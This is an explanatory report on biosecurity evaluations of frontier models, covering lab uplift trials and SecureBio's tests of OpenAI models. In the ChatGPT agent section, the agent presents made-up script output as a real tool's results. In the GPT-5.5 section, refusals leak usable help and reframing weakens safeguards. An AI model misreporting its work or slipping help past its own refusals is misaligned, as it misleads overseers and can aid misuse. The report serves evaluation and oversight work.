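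In the study, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment. This is a very large effect, a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The comparison with experts is less reliable, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Some of the novices had also worked in prompt engineering or AI testing, so they may have been better than most people at getting answers from a model.

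A bigger problem is that the models could do most of these tests alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model working without a person scored 49.2%, nearly double the score of the novices who had AI. A novice could therefore do well by copying the model's answer, and the participants lost points when they didn't. The study shows that ordinary users can get much of a model's biological knowledge out of it, and 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The study doesn't show whether the same people could use that knowledge in a laboratory, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent question.

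### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

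Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three formed the core sequence for making a virus from its genetic code: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Researchers use the virus in question to carry genes into cells. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

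The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded the trial, and each had a representative on its advisory board. The trial is therefore very likely the larger laboratory study that Anthropic said it had co-sponsored through the Forum. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that AI made people worse. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that when only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky participants can substantially change the result.

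The team planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. So the main result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The results for individual steps are more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times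 as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had committed to in advance.

Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models came to think the models helped less, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

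The test was easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let participants attempt the steps separately. It was harder in other ways, because participants could work only during sessions over eight weeks, while a determined attacker might persist for much longer.

### Where the models' advice went wrong

The obvious explanation for the result is that novices lacked hands-on skill, and the original figures for the DNA task seemed to support it. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial recorded 56 as choosing the right DNA fragments, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA, so most of the failures appeared to have happened during the lab work.

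*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenges this reading. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people whom the trial had counted as choosing correctly had ordered both right and wrong fragments, then used the wrong ones. In their final attempt, 27 people used the wrong combination of fragments, and another four used the right fragments but the wrong assembly method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41% compared with 21% on the original count.

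Choosing the fragments takes no manual skill, because a person or a model can do it by reading the sequences. But the models often did it badly. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models frequently produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong reagents. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

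This also helps explain why models scored so well on SecureBio's benchmarks but helped novices so little in the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions carefully and include the information a model needs to answer them. A novice may leave out something important without realizing it, and may not recognize a bad answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than models from 2026, which also no longer made several of the earlier models' consequential mistakes.

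The new figure of 41% probably overstates how well the average participant would do, since people who worked out the right fragments may also have been more careful in the lab. But if all 60 people who ordered materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have made the DNA, twice as many as did. They would still have had to produce the virus, so the reanalysis doesn't show that better advice would have got many more people through the whole sequence. Testing that would require another trial with newer models.

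### Is hands-on skill still a barrier?

In a separate essay, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio staff dispute the idea that inexperience keeps people safe. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to run a protocol correctly takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this expert judgment is a real obstacle, but say the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it.

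The trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which the team had expected to be hard for beginners. However, only about one person in 16 finished the whole core sequence in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory. The argument also implies that a model adds less by teaching basic skills if novices can learn them from videos and published protocols. Its help would matter most for unfamiliar failures, the kind of problem the VCT tests.

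People with some training may therefore gain more from AI than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and are better at judging the answers. This is plausible and fits the novices' trouble with incorrect advice. But the laboratory trial excluded experienced people, and Righetti says that trials of expert teams working on novel threats will be much harder to run. It is difficult to recruit the teams, define success in original research and keep the work safe. As a result, there is much less evidence about the risks covered by OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 than about the risks from amateurs, which the lower thresholds cover.

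### Why developers still rely on test scores

Laboratory trials are too slow for most release decisions. According to METR, developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out during that time. The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti considers that affordable compared with the cost of building benchmarks, and sees a shortage of skilled staff as the bigger obstacle.

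No trial can cover the whole path to a weapon either. Steph Guerra, who heads RAND's work on AI and biology, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that researchers can't let someone build a bioweapon to see whether AI helps. *BioTIER* (2026), SecureBio's paper on its refusal test, concludes that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

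SecureBio's Mueller and Donoughe wrote in February 2026 that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question", and they made answering it a priority for the year. The joint analysis with RAND provides part of an answer, but it explains only why one set of older models failed to help, and it doesn't give developers a way to convert a VCT score into a probability of harm.

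Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean. Between trials, developers would continue to run benchmarks on every release. He also thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because filters for dangerous biological content probably take months to develop.

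His plan assumes that a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model after releasing it, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the weights. Reflection AI ran a quicker kind of uplift trial before releasing the weights of its model Beam. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus using Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model, and graders looked for 14 things that a workable protocol should contain. Beam's users scored lower, but the sample was small and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nobody tested the protocols in a laboratory, and Reflection AI's own laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

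## Did SecureBio's findings lead OpenAI to its first High classification?

SecureBio's findings very likely contributed to OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as High, but they probably didn't lead to it by themselves. OpenAI had expected for months that one of its next models would reach that level, and it might well have made the same decision without the findings.

ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and work through long tasks for a user. In its July 17 system card, OpenAI says it saw "an incremental improvement" over earlier models, which were already close to the threshold for High. OpenAI believed that several recent gains, even if each looked small, could together push a model past that threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group recommended the High classification. OpenAI doesn't name any test or outside group as decisive, so SecureBio's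 influence depends largely on how much of the improvement SecureBio's staff found.

### What SecureBio found in ChatGPT agent

Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested a helpful-only version of the agent. They typed questions into the chat interface by hand, so they tried only samples from their benchmarks. According to OpenAI's summary, they found that the agent performed roughly as well as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released in April, on tasks that gain little from searching and combining sources, and better than o3 on tasks that gain more. They thought this gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

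Most of the written tests used hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly at most three times in ten runs, and control questions, which o3 had always answered correctly. The agent received 15 hard questions and 10 control questions from the VCT, SecureBio's best-known test. It answered the control questions correctly and failed the hard ones, much as o3 had, so the test showed no gain over o3.

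SecureBio also tried ten questions each from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, but the agent's behavior apparently changed during testing. It stopped doing long chains of searches and reasoning and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores were lower than o3's. These scores are weak evidence of how the product OpenAI released would perform, because the agent may have had a temporary fault when SecureBio tested it.

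The clearest gain came from World-Class Biology, the test of rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appeared in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

Results on the agentic tasks were mixed. The agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of Fragment Design, the DNA design task. It partly succeeded at a task that involved getting around an established control on access to pathogens, and it avoided an error that had commonly stopped earlier models. When SecureBio asked it to use a protein-design tool, it couldn't install or run the software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

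Two PhD virologists, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours red-teaming the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle several related requests at once, from background reading to practical advice. SecureBio's red-teaming suggested that the agent was better than o3 at identifying ways to cause the most harm with the least effort.

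### How strong is four out of ten?

The World-Class Biology result is the only gain over o3 that OpenAI's summary of the assessment puts into numbers. An average of 1.5 correct out of ten is a 15% chance per question. If the agent were no better than o3, and each question were an independent 15% chance, the probability of four or more correct answers would be

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(10, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.05.

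An agent no better than o3 would therefore do this well about once in 20 attempts. Luck is an even weaker explanation because the questions surely differ in difficulty. For example, if o3 always got one question right, got another right half the time and never got the rest right, it would still average 1.5, but a model with the same abilities could never get four.

However, SecureBio selected questions that o3 usually failed, which weakens the result. If it used the same ten runs to select the questions and to calculate the average, some of o3's failures were probably bad luck, and 1.5 is too low. With a true average of 2, the chance of four or more correct answers rises to about 12%. Because o3 scored so low on these questions, the agent's score could also be much higher than o3's but only slightly lower. The agent may have failed other questions that o3 could answer, and OpenAI reports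 no control questions for this test.

The gain is probably real, since it appeared on questions where literature searches help and the virologists independently noticed the same strength. But it is a gain in finding and combining published information. It doesn't show that the agent had become better at biology in general, and the VCT result suggests that it hadn't.

### The rest of the evidence

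OpenAI's card lists seven lines of biological and chemical evidence:

| Evidence | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of a biological attack | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 with web access |
| SecureBio's 350 virology questions, run by OpenAI | No higher than earlier models; every model tested, even GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions about faulty lab protocols | Highest score of the models compared, but below the median expert's 42% |
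| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but below the expert consensus (80%) |
| Signature Science's scenarios | No significant help in designing new threats |
| SecureBio's outside assessment | About level with o3, but better on tasks that need searching |
| Hands-on trials by seven biosecurity experts | Average success of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

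ProtocolQA may have mattered a good deal. METR (2025), which reviewed some of OpenAI's biological testing that summer, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA could be especially important to whether OpenAI rated a model High. ChatGPT agent set a new best score on ProtocolQA but still fell short of the experts, so the result remained a reason for reassurance. The agent's lead over o3 looked larger because OpenAI had lowered o3's earlier score of 43% after taking further steps against contamination.

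The seven experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. On questions that didn't require tools, they rated its answers about as good as a specialist's. They thought it could help people substantially, especially graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. This evidence is ambiguous for a threshold about novices, because the experts expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most.

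SecureBio's assessment was therefore one of the few pieces of evidence OpenAI had of an improvement over o3, and it described that improvement in the most detail. It matches OpenAI's stated reason for the High classification better than the scores on SecureBio's 350 questions do, since those scores hadn't risen.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, also publicly credited outside experts, though he didn't name SecureBio. He wrote that the risk was "very real" according to OpenAI's evaluations and "those of our experts", as Fortune reported in Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025). He added that without safeguards the agent could give advice closer to a specialist's, which sounds at least as much like the seven experts' ratings as like SecureBio's findings.

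### What OpenAI already expected

OpenAI had been predicting since February 2025 that its models would soon reach High. In its system card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web at length and writes reports, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future" and said it was investing more in safeguards. OpenAI repeated this almost word for word in its April card for o3 and o4-mini, although its Safety Advisory Group found that neither model had reached High.

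By June, OpenAI's forecast was firmer. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which OpenAI published a month before ChatGPT agent launched, stated that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that OpenAI expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. ChatGPT agent was an obvious candidate because it belonged to the same family as o3 and combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that could use a web browser.

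SecureBio's questions may have influenced the forecast. In both cards, OpenAI based the forecast on "several of our biology evaluations", and its tests included virology troubleshooting questions that the April card credits to SecureBio. But GPT-4o, a much older model, had already beaten the human baseline on these questions, so OpenAI couldn't have learned from them that its newest models were approaching the threshold. It could have learned only that it had lost one reason for reassurance, a score below the human baseline, some time before.

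In April, SecureBio only supplied questions for OpenAI's system card. The outside assessors OpenAI listed for o3 covered autonomy, deception and cybersecurity, and government institutes in the United States and Britain tested the model's biological capabilities. By July, SecureBio's staff were also examining OpenAI's model themselves.

### Did SecureBio cause the decision, contribute to it or confirm it?

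OpenAI might have left ChatGPT agent below High without SecureBio's findings, because the other evidence mostly showed little improvement over earlier models and OpenAI had released o3 below High only three months earlier. OpenAI told METR that it has unpublished "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High biological capability, and a SecureBio score could in principle have crossed one. But the agent scored no higher than earlier models on the SecureBio test that OpenAI ran in full, and ten hand-picked questions are a poor fit for a threshold set in advance. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive evidence, so a single result probably didn't decide the classification.

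SecureBio's comparison of the new model with o3 was directly relevant to whether OpenAI should classify it as High. The best evidence that SecureBio merely confirmed what OpenAI had already decided is OpenAI's earlier forecasts. OpenAI had announced that a successor to o3 would probably be High and had prepared safeguards for one, and it could adopt the label as a precaution, without proof. But the forecasts were about some upcoming model, so OpenAI still had to decide whether this one crossed the threshold.

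SecureBio most likely contributed evidence to a decision that OpenAI was already inclined to make. SecureBio's staff described how web search and multi-step work could help a malicious user, which made it harder to dismiss the agent as just o3 with a browser. OpenAI has not published the Safety Advisory Group's deliberations, so we don't know how much this mattered to the group. A memo citing SecureBio as the main reason for the decision would change this assessment considerably.

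### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI applied these protections to ChatGPT agent:

- It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology.
- A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology. A second model then examines the biological content and judges whether an answer is safe to show.
- Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seek dangerous material. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, notify the police.
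- Selected researchers can report universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many dangerous requests, through a bug bounty program. A response team fixes the flaws.
- Security controls reduce the risk that someone steals the helpful-only version.

OpenAI also planned a program that would give vetted scientists a less restricted model. Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she also asked how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect a real attempt at misuse.

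In OpenAI's own tests, biologists wrote difficult prompts to try to get dangerous answers. The model, relying on its training alone, responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. The second-stage monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in another deliberately hard test set. Heidecke had told Axios that OpenAI needed "near perfection" and that 99% would not be enough. The results show why OpenAI wanted several layers of safeguards, though they don't measure failures in ordinary use, because OpenAI filled the tests with the hardest cases.

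OpenAI also tested a version of ChatGPT agent with safeguards on people without a biology background. Participants answered quiz questions about two biological agents, with or without ChatGPT agent. Those who had it scored 50.5% on one quiz and 36.9% on the other, compared with 44.7% and 37.8% for those who didn't. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect, so the results can't rule out a smaller one.

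The High classification required safeguards, but OpenAI had begun most of the work on them before making that decision. OpenAI says the work built on more than a year of effort, and in June it reported that initial versions of the safeguards were already running on many models, including o3. It lists SecureBio among the experts who reviewed the threat model behind the safeguards, but it doesn't link any particular safeguard to SecureBio's assessment of the agent. Britain's AI Security Institute had a more visible effect. Its staff found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven.

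### SecureBio's review of the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Since anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, and tested whether it reached High. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach High.

SecureBio reviewed the method and tested the resulting model. The other reviewers were METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, details of the training data and earlier results, and could question the researchers for an hour. METR notes that OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and didn't ask METR whether to release the weights.

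In its card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent. The changes it adopted include:

- a clearer description of the attackers it had in mind, including their money, skills and data
- more training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and a new test of that skill with unpublished material
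- the latest version of SecureBio's virology test in place of an outdated one
- clearer reporting of expert baselines and of failures caused by refusals

OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little from doing more. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same information. The third was to combine open and closed models, so that an open model would answer whatever a closed one refused. OpenAI thought this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions in most of its tests.

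OpenAI doesn't identify who made each recommendation, and the published counts don't show it either. METR made 17 of the 22 and says OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, which would leave SecureBio and Kang with five, two of them adopted. But METR marked only six of its own as highly urgent, which would leave six highly urgent recommendations among the other five. OpenAI and METR must therefore have counted differently.

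The virology update was probably SecureBio's suggestion. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same month, states that OpenAI switched to a harder format on SecureBio's recommendation. The new format is all-or-nothing, while earlier cards used a single-answer version, which explains why the expert baseline in OpenAI's cards fell from 40% to 22.1%. This is a clear case of SecureBio changing a test at OpenAI, though not a safeguard. The change made little difference to the conclusion, since every model in the comparison also beat the experts in the new format.

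OpenAI listed its criteria for a High classification among the points it had clarified, but METR considered the issue only partly addressed because OpenAI still hadn't published its thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how close a SecureBio result comes to changing a classification.

OpenAI's two accounts of SecureBio's own tests of gpt-oss also differ, and the card's is more reassuring. The card reports that the retrained model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that it performed about as well as o3 on average. Both may be right, because the paper compares the models on four sets of questions, while the card also covers longer tasks and red-teaming.

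Wallace and colleagues write that their results, which include SecureBio's, contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. SecureBio's evidence therefore supported a release as well as a precaution. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss with the best open-weight model available to it, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That comparison was out of date before OpenAI finished its assessment, because two strong competing models had appeared. OpenAI ran the new comparisons itself.

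### GPT-5 and the comparison with o3

OpenAI published the GPT-5 card on August 7. It again treated the model's reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High, and again said that it had no definitive evidence. This time SecureBio could run its tests automatically and in full, with ten runs of each:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3 | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
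| VCT | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | not reported |
| VCT, text-only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 46.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 47.3% |

SecureBio concluded that gpt-5-thinking performed much like o3. With refusals removed, it did slightly worse than o3 on the agentic tasks of designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, slightly better when it also had to evade screening, and almost the same on a long-form virology design task. With its safeguards in place, it refused every prompt in the agentic and long-form tests.

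The helpful-only versions didn't always do better than the ordinary ones. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored almost 11 points lower than the ordinary version, and the gap was similar for o3. The models rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could do little to raise their scores, and the extra training may have made the answers worse. The two versions of gpt-5-thinking were also different checkpoints, which could explain some of the difference. If helpful-only training also weakened ChatGPT agent, SecureBio's assessment in July may have understated what the agent could do.

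OpenAI's own tests didn't show a large advance from o3 to gpt-5-thinking either. On the new test of unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-5-thinking led o3 by one percentage point. On the tacit knowledge questions, o3 still scored highest. Yet OpenAI placed o3 below High in April and treated gpt-5-thinking as High in August.

OpenAI had already built safeguards for ChatGPT agent, so extending them to GPT-5 was relatively easy. A High classification would probably have blocked the release of gpt-oss, because users could remove the safeguards. There were also technical reasons to treat gpt-oss differently. It couldn't process images, and even the retrained version did worse than o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's internal biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it makes these decisions through "a holistic process" that considers available safeguards as well as test results and threat models.

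SecureBio found that gpt-5-thinking was about level with o3, and that the retrained gpt-oss was too on SecureBio's question sets. OpenAI classified gpt-5-thinking as High and the retrained gpt-oss as below High, so SecureBio's comparison with o3 can't have settled either decision.

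## What did SecureBio find in OpenAI's models of 2026, and how did OpenAI report it?

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models it had tested on biology, and that both could be useful to experts. OpenAI reported the scores accurately but described GPT-5.5's safeguards more favorably than SecureBio's own report did. Neither assessment appears to have changed a release. OpenAI already treated its leading models as High, so there was little doubt about that classification.

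### GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI had turned off its filters on biological content, but the model could still refuse to answer. SecureBio found that the later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the VCT, the highest of any model it had tested, and beat every virologist who had taken the test. The table compares the later checkpoint with the reasoning version of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and are the best scores from any version SecureBio tested.

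| Test | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 checkpoint, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 41.4% | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 53.2% | 68.3% |

On the first three tests, most of the year's gain came before GPT-5.6. World-Class Biology is the exception, and GPT-5.5's score on that test is somewhat uncertain.

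GPT-5.4, the previous leading model, had scored 57.2% on World-Class Biology, but it refused about 16% of the questions and SecureBio left those out of the score. If it had answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 48% to 64%. The scores therefore can't establish which of the two models could answer more of the questions correctly.

The agentic results were strong but less conclusive. On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't set a record on any. Its biological reasoning was good, but it sometimes made simple mistakes, such as submitting a Python script with the wrong indentation. On ABLE, the protein-design test, it often didn't comply with requests, but when it did, it performed about as well as other leading models.

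Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. In one exchange, the later checkpoint received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed experiments that largely matched those of a real study. The study was unpublished, so the model probably hadn't copied the plan. The model also interpreted two of the study's figures correctly, and more fully than GPT-5.4 did. This is only one example, but it tests whether a model can plan good research, which SecureBio's question sets mostly don't.

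The same checkpoint sometimes misread published papers and, when questioned further, defended its false conclusions until the scientist pointed out the error. Experts are more likely than novices to catch such mistakes, which is one reason to expect more uplift for experts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GPT-5.5, and unlike SecureBio, it had a version with reduced refusals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the center saw no broad increase in security-relevant biological capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. On SecureBio's question sets, GPT-5.5 scored about 6 to 11 percentage points higher than the ordinary version of GPT-5. Both findings may be right, because the center tested whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical national-security scenarios, and a model can improve at difficult exam questions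 without becoming much more useful in such scenarios.

### Refusals that still contained help

In conversation, both checkpoints usually recognized dangerous questions. Their answers covered concepts but left out practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit the help a novice could get. Experienced people need fewer details, and they might still learn what a project's main obstacles are or how to use biological design tools.

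The experts could sometimes weaken refusals by framing a request as harmless. In one case, the model wrote that it could help if the user's goal was legitimate, then continued although the user had not shown that it was. In another, a checkpoint recognized that the requested work might make a virus more dangerous and still gave specific, scientifically sound suggestions. The models avoided writing protocols but supplied search terms for finding existing ones.

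The agentic tests had the same problem. In Screening Evasion, the later checkpoint refused wholly or partly in 23% of runs, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In one ABLE task, SecureBio asked it to recommend a protein-design tool for a potentially harmful purpose. It declined, then listed several of the correct answers as general information. On at least three ABLE tasks, its average score was higher than the share of runs in which it hadn't refused, so it must have earned credit in some runs where it had.

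Refusal rates can therefore make a model look safer than it is, because a tester who scores every refusal as zero will miss any help the model gave while refusing.

However, SecureBio's findings apply to the model without its filters. The filters in the released product would have checked the same answers and might have blocked many of them. SecureBio didn't test how many they would block, and it didn't systematically try to jailbreak the model.

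### How OpenAI summarized the GPT-5.5 assessment

OpenAI published its system card on April 23, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. The card's summary of the assessment agrees with SecureBio's report on most points:

| Subject | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | At or near the top, above the experts | The same |
| Agentic tests | Strong but less conclusive | The same |
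| Guardrails compared with the previous leading model | Consistent with GPT-5.4 | Stronger |
| Effect of wording | Varying the prompt could weaken refusals | Not mentioned |
| Help inside refusals | Found in agentic tests and conversations | Not mentioned |
| Jailbreaks | Not tested systematically, so robustness is uncertain | The same |
| Expert users | Help with sophisticated planning remains a critical concern | The same |

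OpenAI repeated, almost word for word, SecureBio's most worrying conclusion, that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". It also kept the warning that a highly motivated user might get around the safeguards. But the one contradiction and both omissions in its account concern how well GPT-5.5 refuses, and all three make the model look safer.

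The differences between the two texts may not have been deliberate. The texts share so many sentences that OpenAI probably worked from a version of SecureBio's report, or from a summary that SecureBio supplied. It isn't clear which text came out first. SecureBio may have written "stronger" in a draft and changed its mind later, or OpenAI may have changed the wording itself, and only the drafts could show which.

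The evidence for "stronger" is weak, whoever chose the word. SecureBio's scientists found it hard to compare GPT-5.5 directly with GPT-5.4 because the models had different guardrails during testing. On BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but only GPT-5.4 had its filters on. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. The filters may explain much of that drop.

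OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, a test of how often each model responds safely to dangerous biological prompts without help from filters. On the most severe prompts, GPT-5.4 responded safely 96.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 95.8%. On dual-use prompts, the figures were 95.5% and 92.6%. By this measure, GPT-5.5's learned refusals were no stronger than GPT-5.4's and were probably a little weaker on dual-use questions, so SecureBio's "consistent with" is the better description.

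OpenAI also wrote that it was releasing GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". That may well be true of the safeguards as a whole, since OpenAI had expanded its protections against cyberattacks for the launch. But someone who read only the card would probably conclude that the model itself had become better at withholding dangerous biological information.

SecureBio says in its principles for model assessment that it publishes its own reports alongside developers' reports so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Without SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report, outsiders couldn't have known that refusals sometimes came with usable help. SecureBio also promises to publish corrections to its own reports, but it can't correct OpenAI's summary.

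### GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio's next assessment for OpenAI covered two checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and a helpful-only version. OpenAI again turned off the filters on biological content. SecureBio found that the model likely to be released set records on every knowledge test except the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and outscored every human expert on all four tests.

The largest gain over GPT-5.5 was on the World-Class Biology test, at about nine percentage points. That gain matters more for OpenAI's Critical threshold than for its High threshold. But the test's questions have known answers, and designing a new threat requires much more than recalling rare facts.

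On ABLE, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. The most striking agentic result came from the helpful-only version, which set a record on a test of evading DNA screening. In the large majority of its attempts, it found a method that gets past a commercial screening algorithm. The method was already known, and SecureBio thought it would be inconvenient for a malicious user to carry out. The version with learned refusals declined the task.

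SecureBio's biologists also queried the helpful-only version themselves. They judged that it gave experts "meaningful" uplift on dual-use tasks, though people still had to make up for its limited judgment and perspective. Its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous material, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different mutations. The uplift finding was the biologists' judgment, not the result of a controlled trial, so it does not measure how much better experts did with the model than without it.

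### Two scores for GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology

SecureBio scored the GPT-5.5 checkpoint at 53.2% on World-Class Biology in its April assessment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7% on the same test and attributes the comparison to SecureBio. Neither organization appears to have explained the difference.

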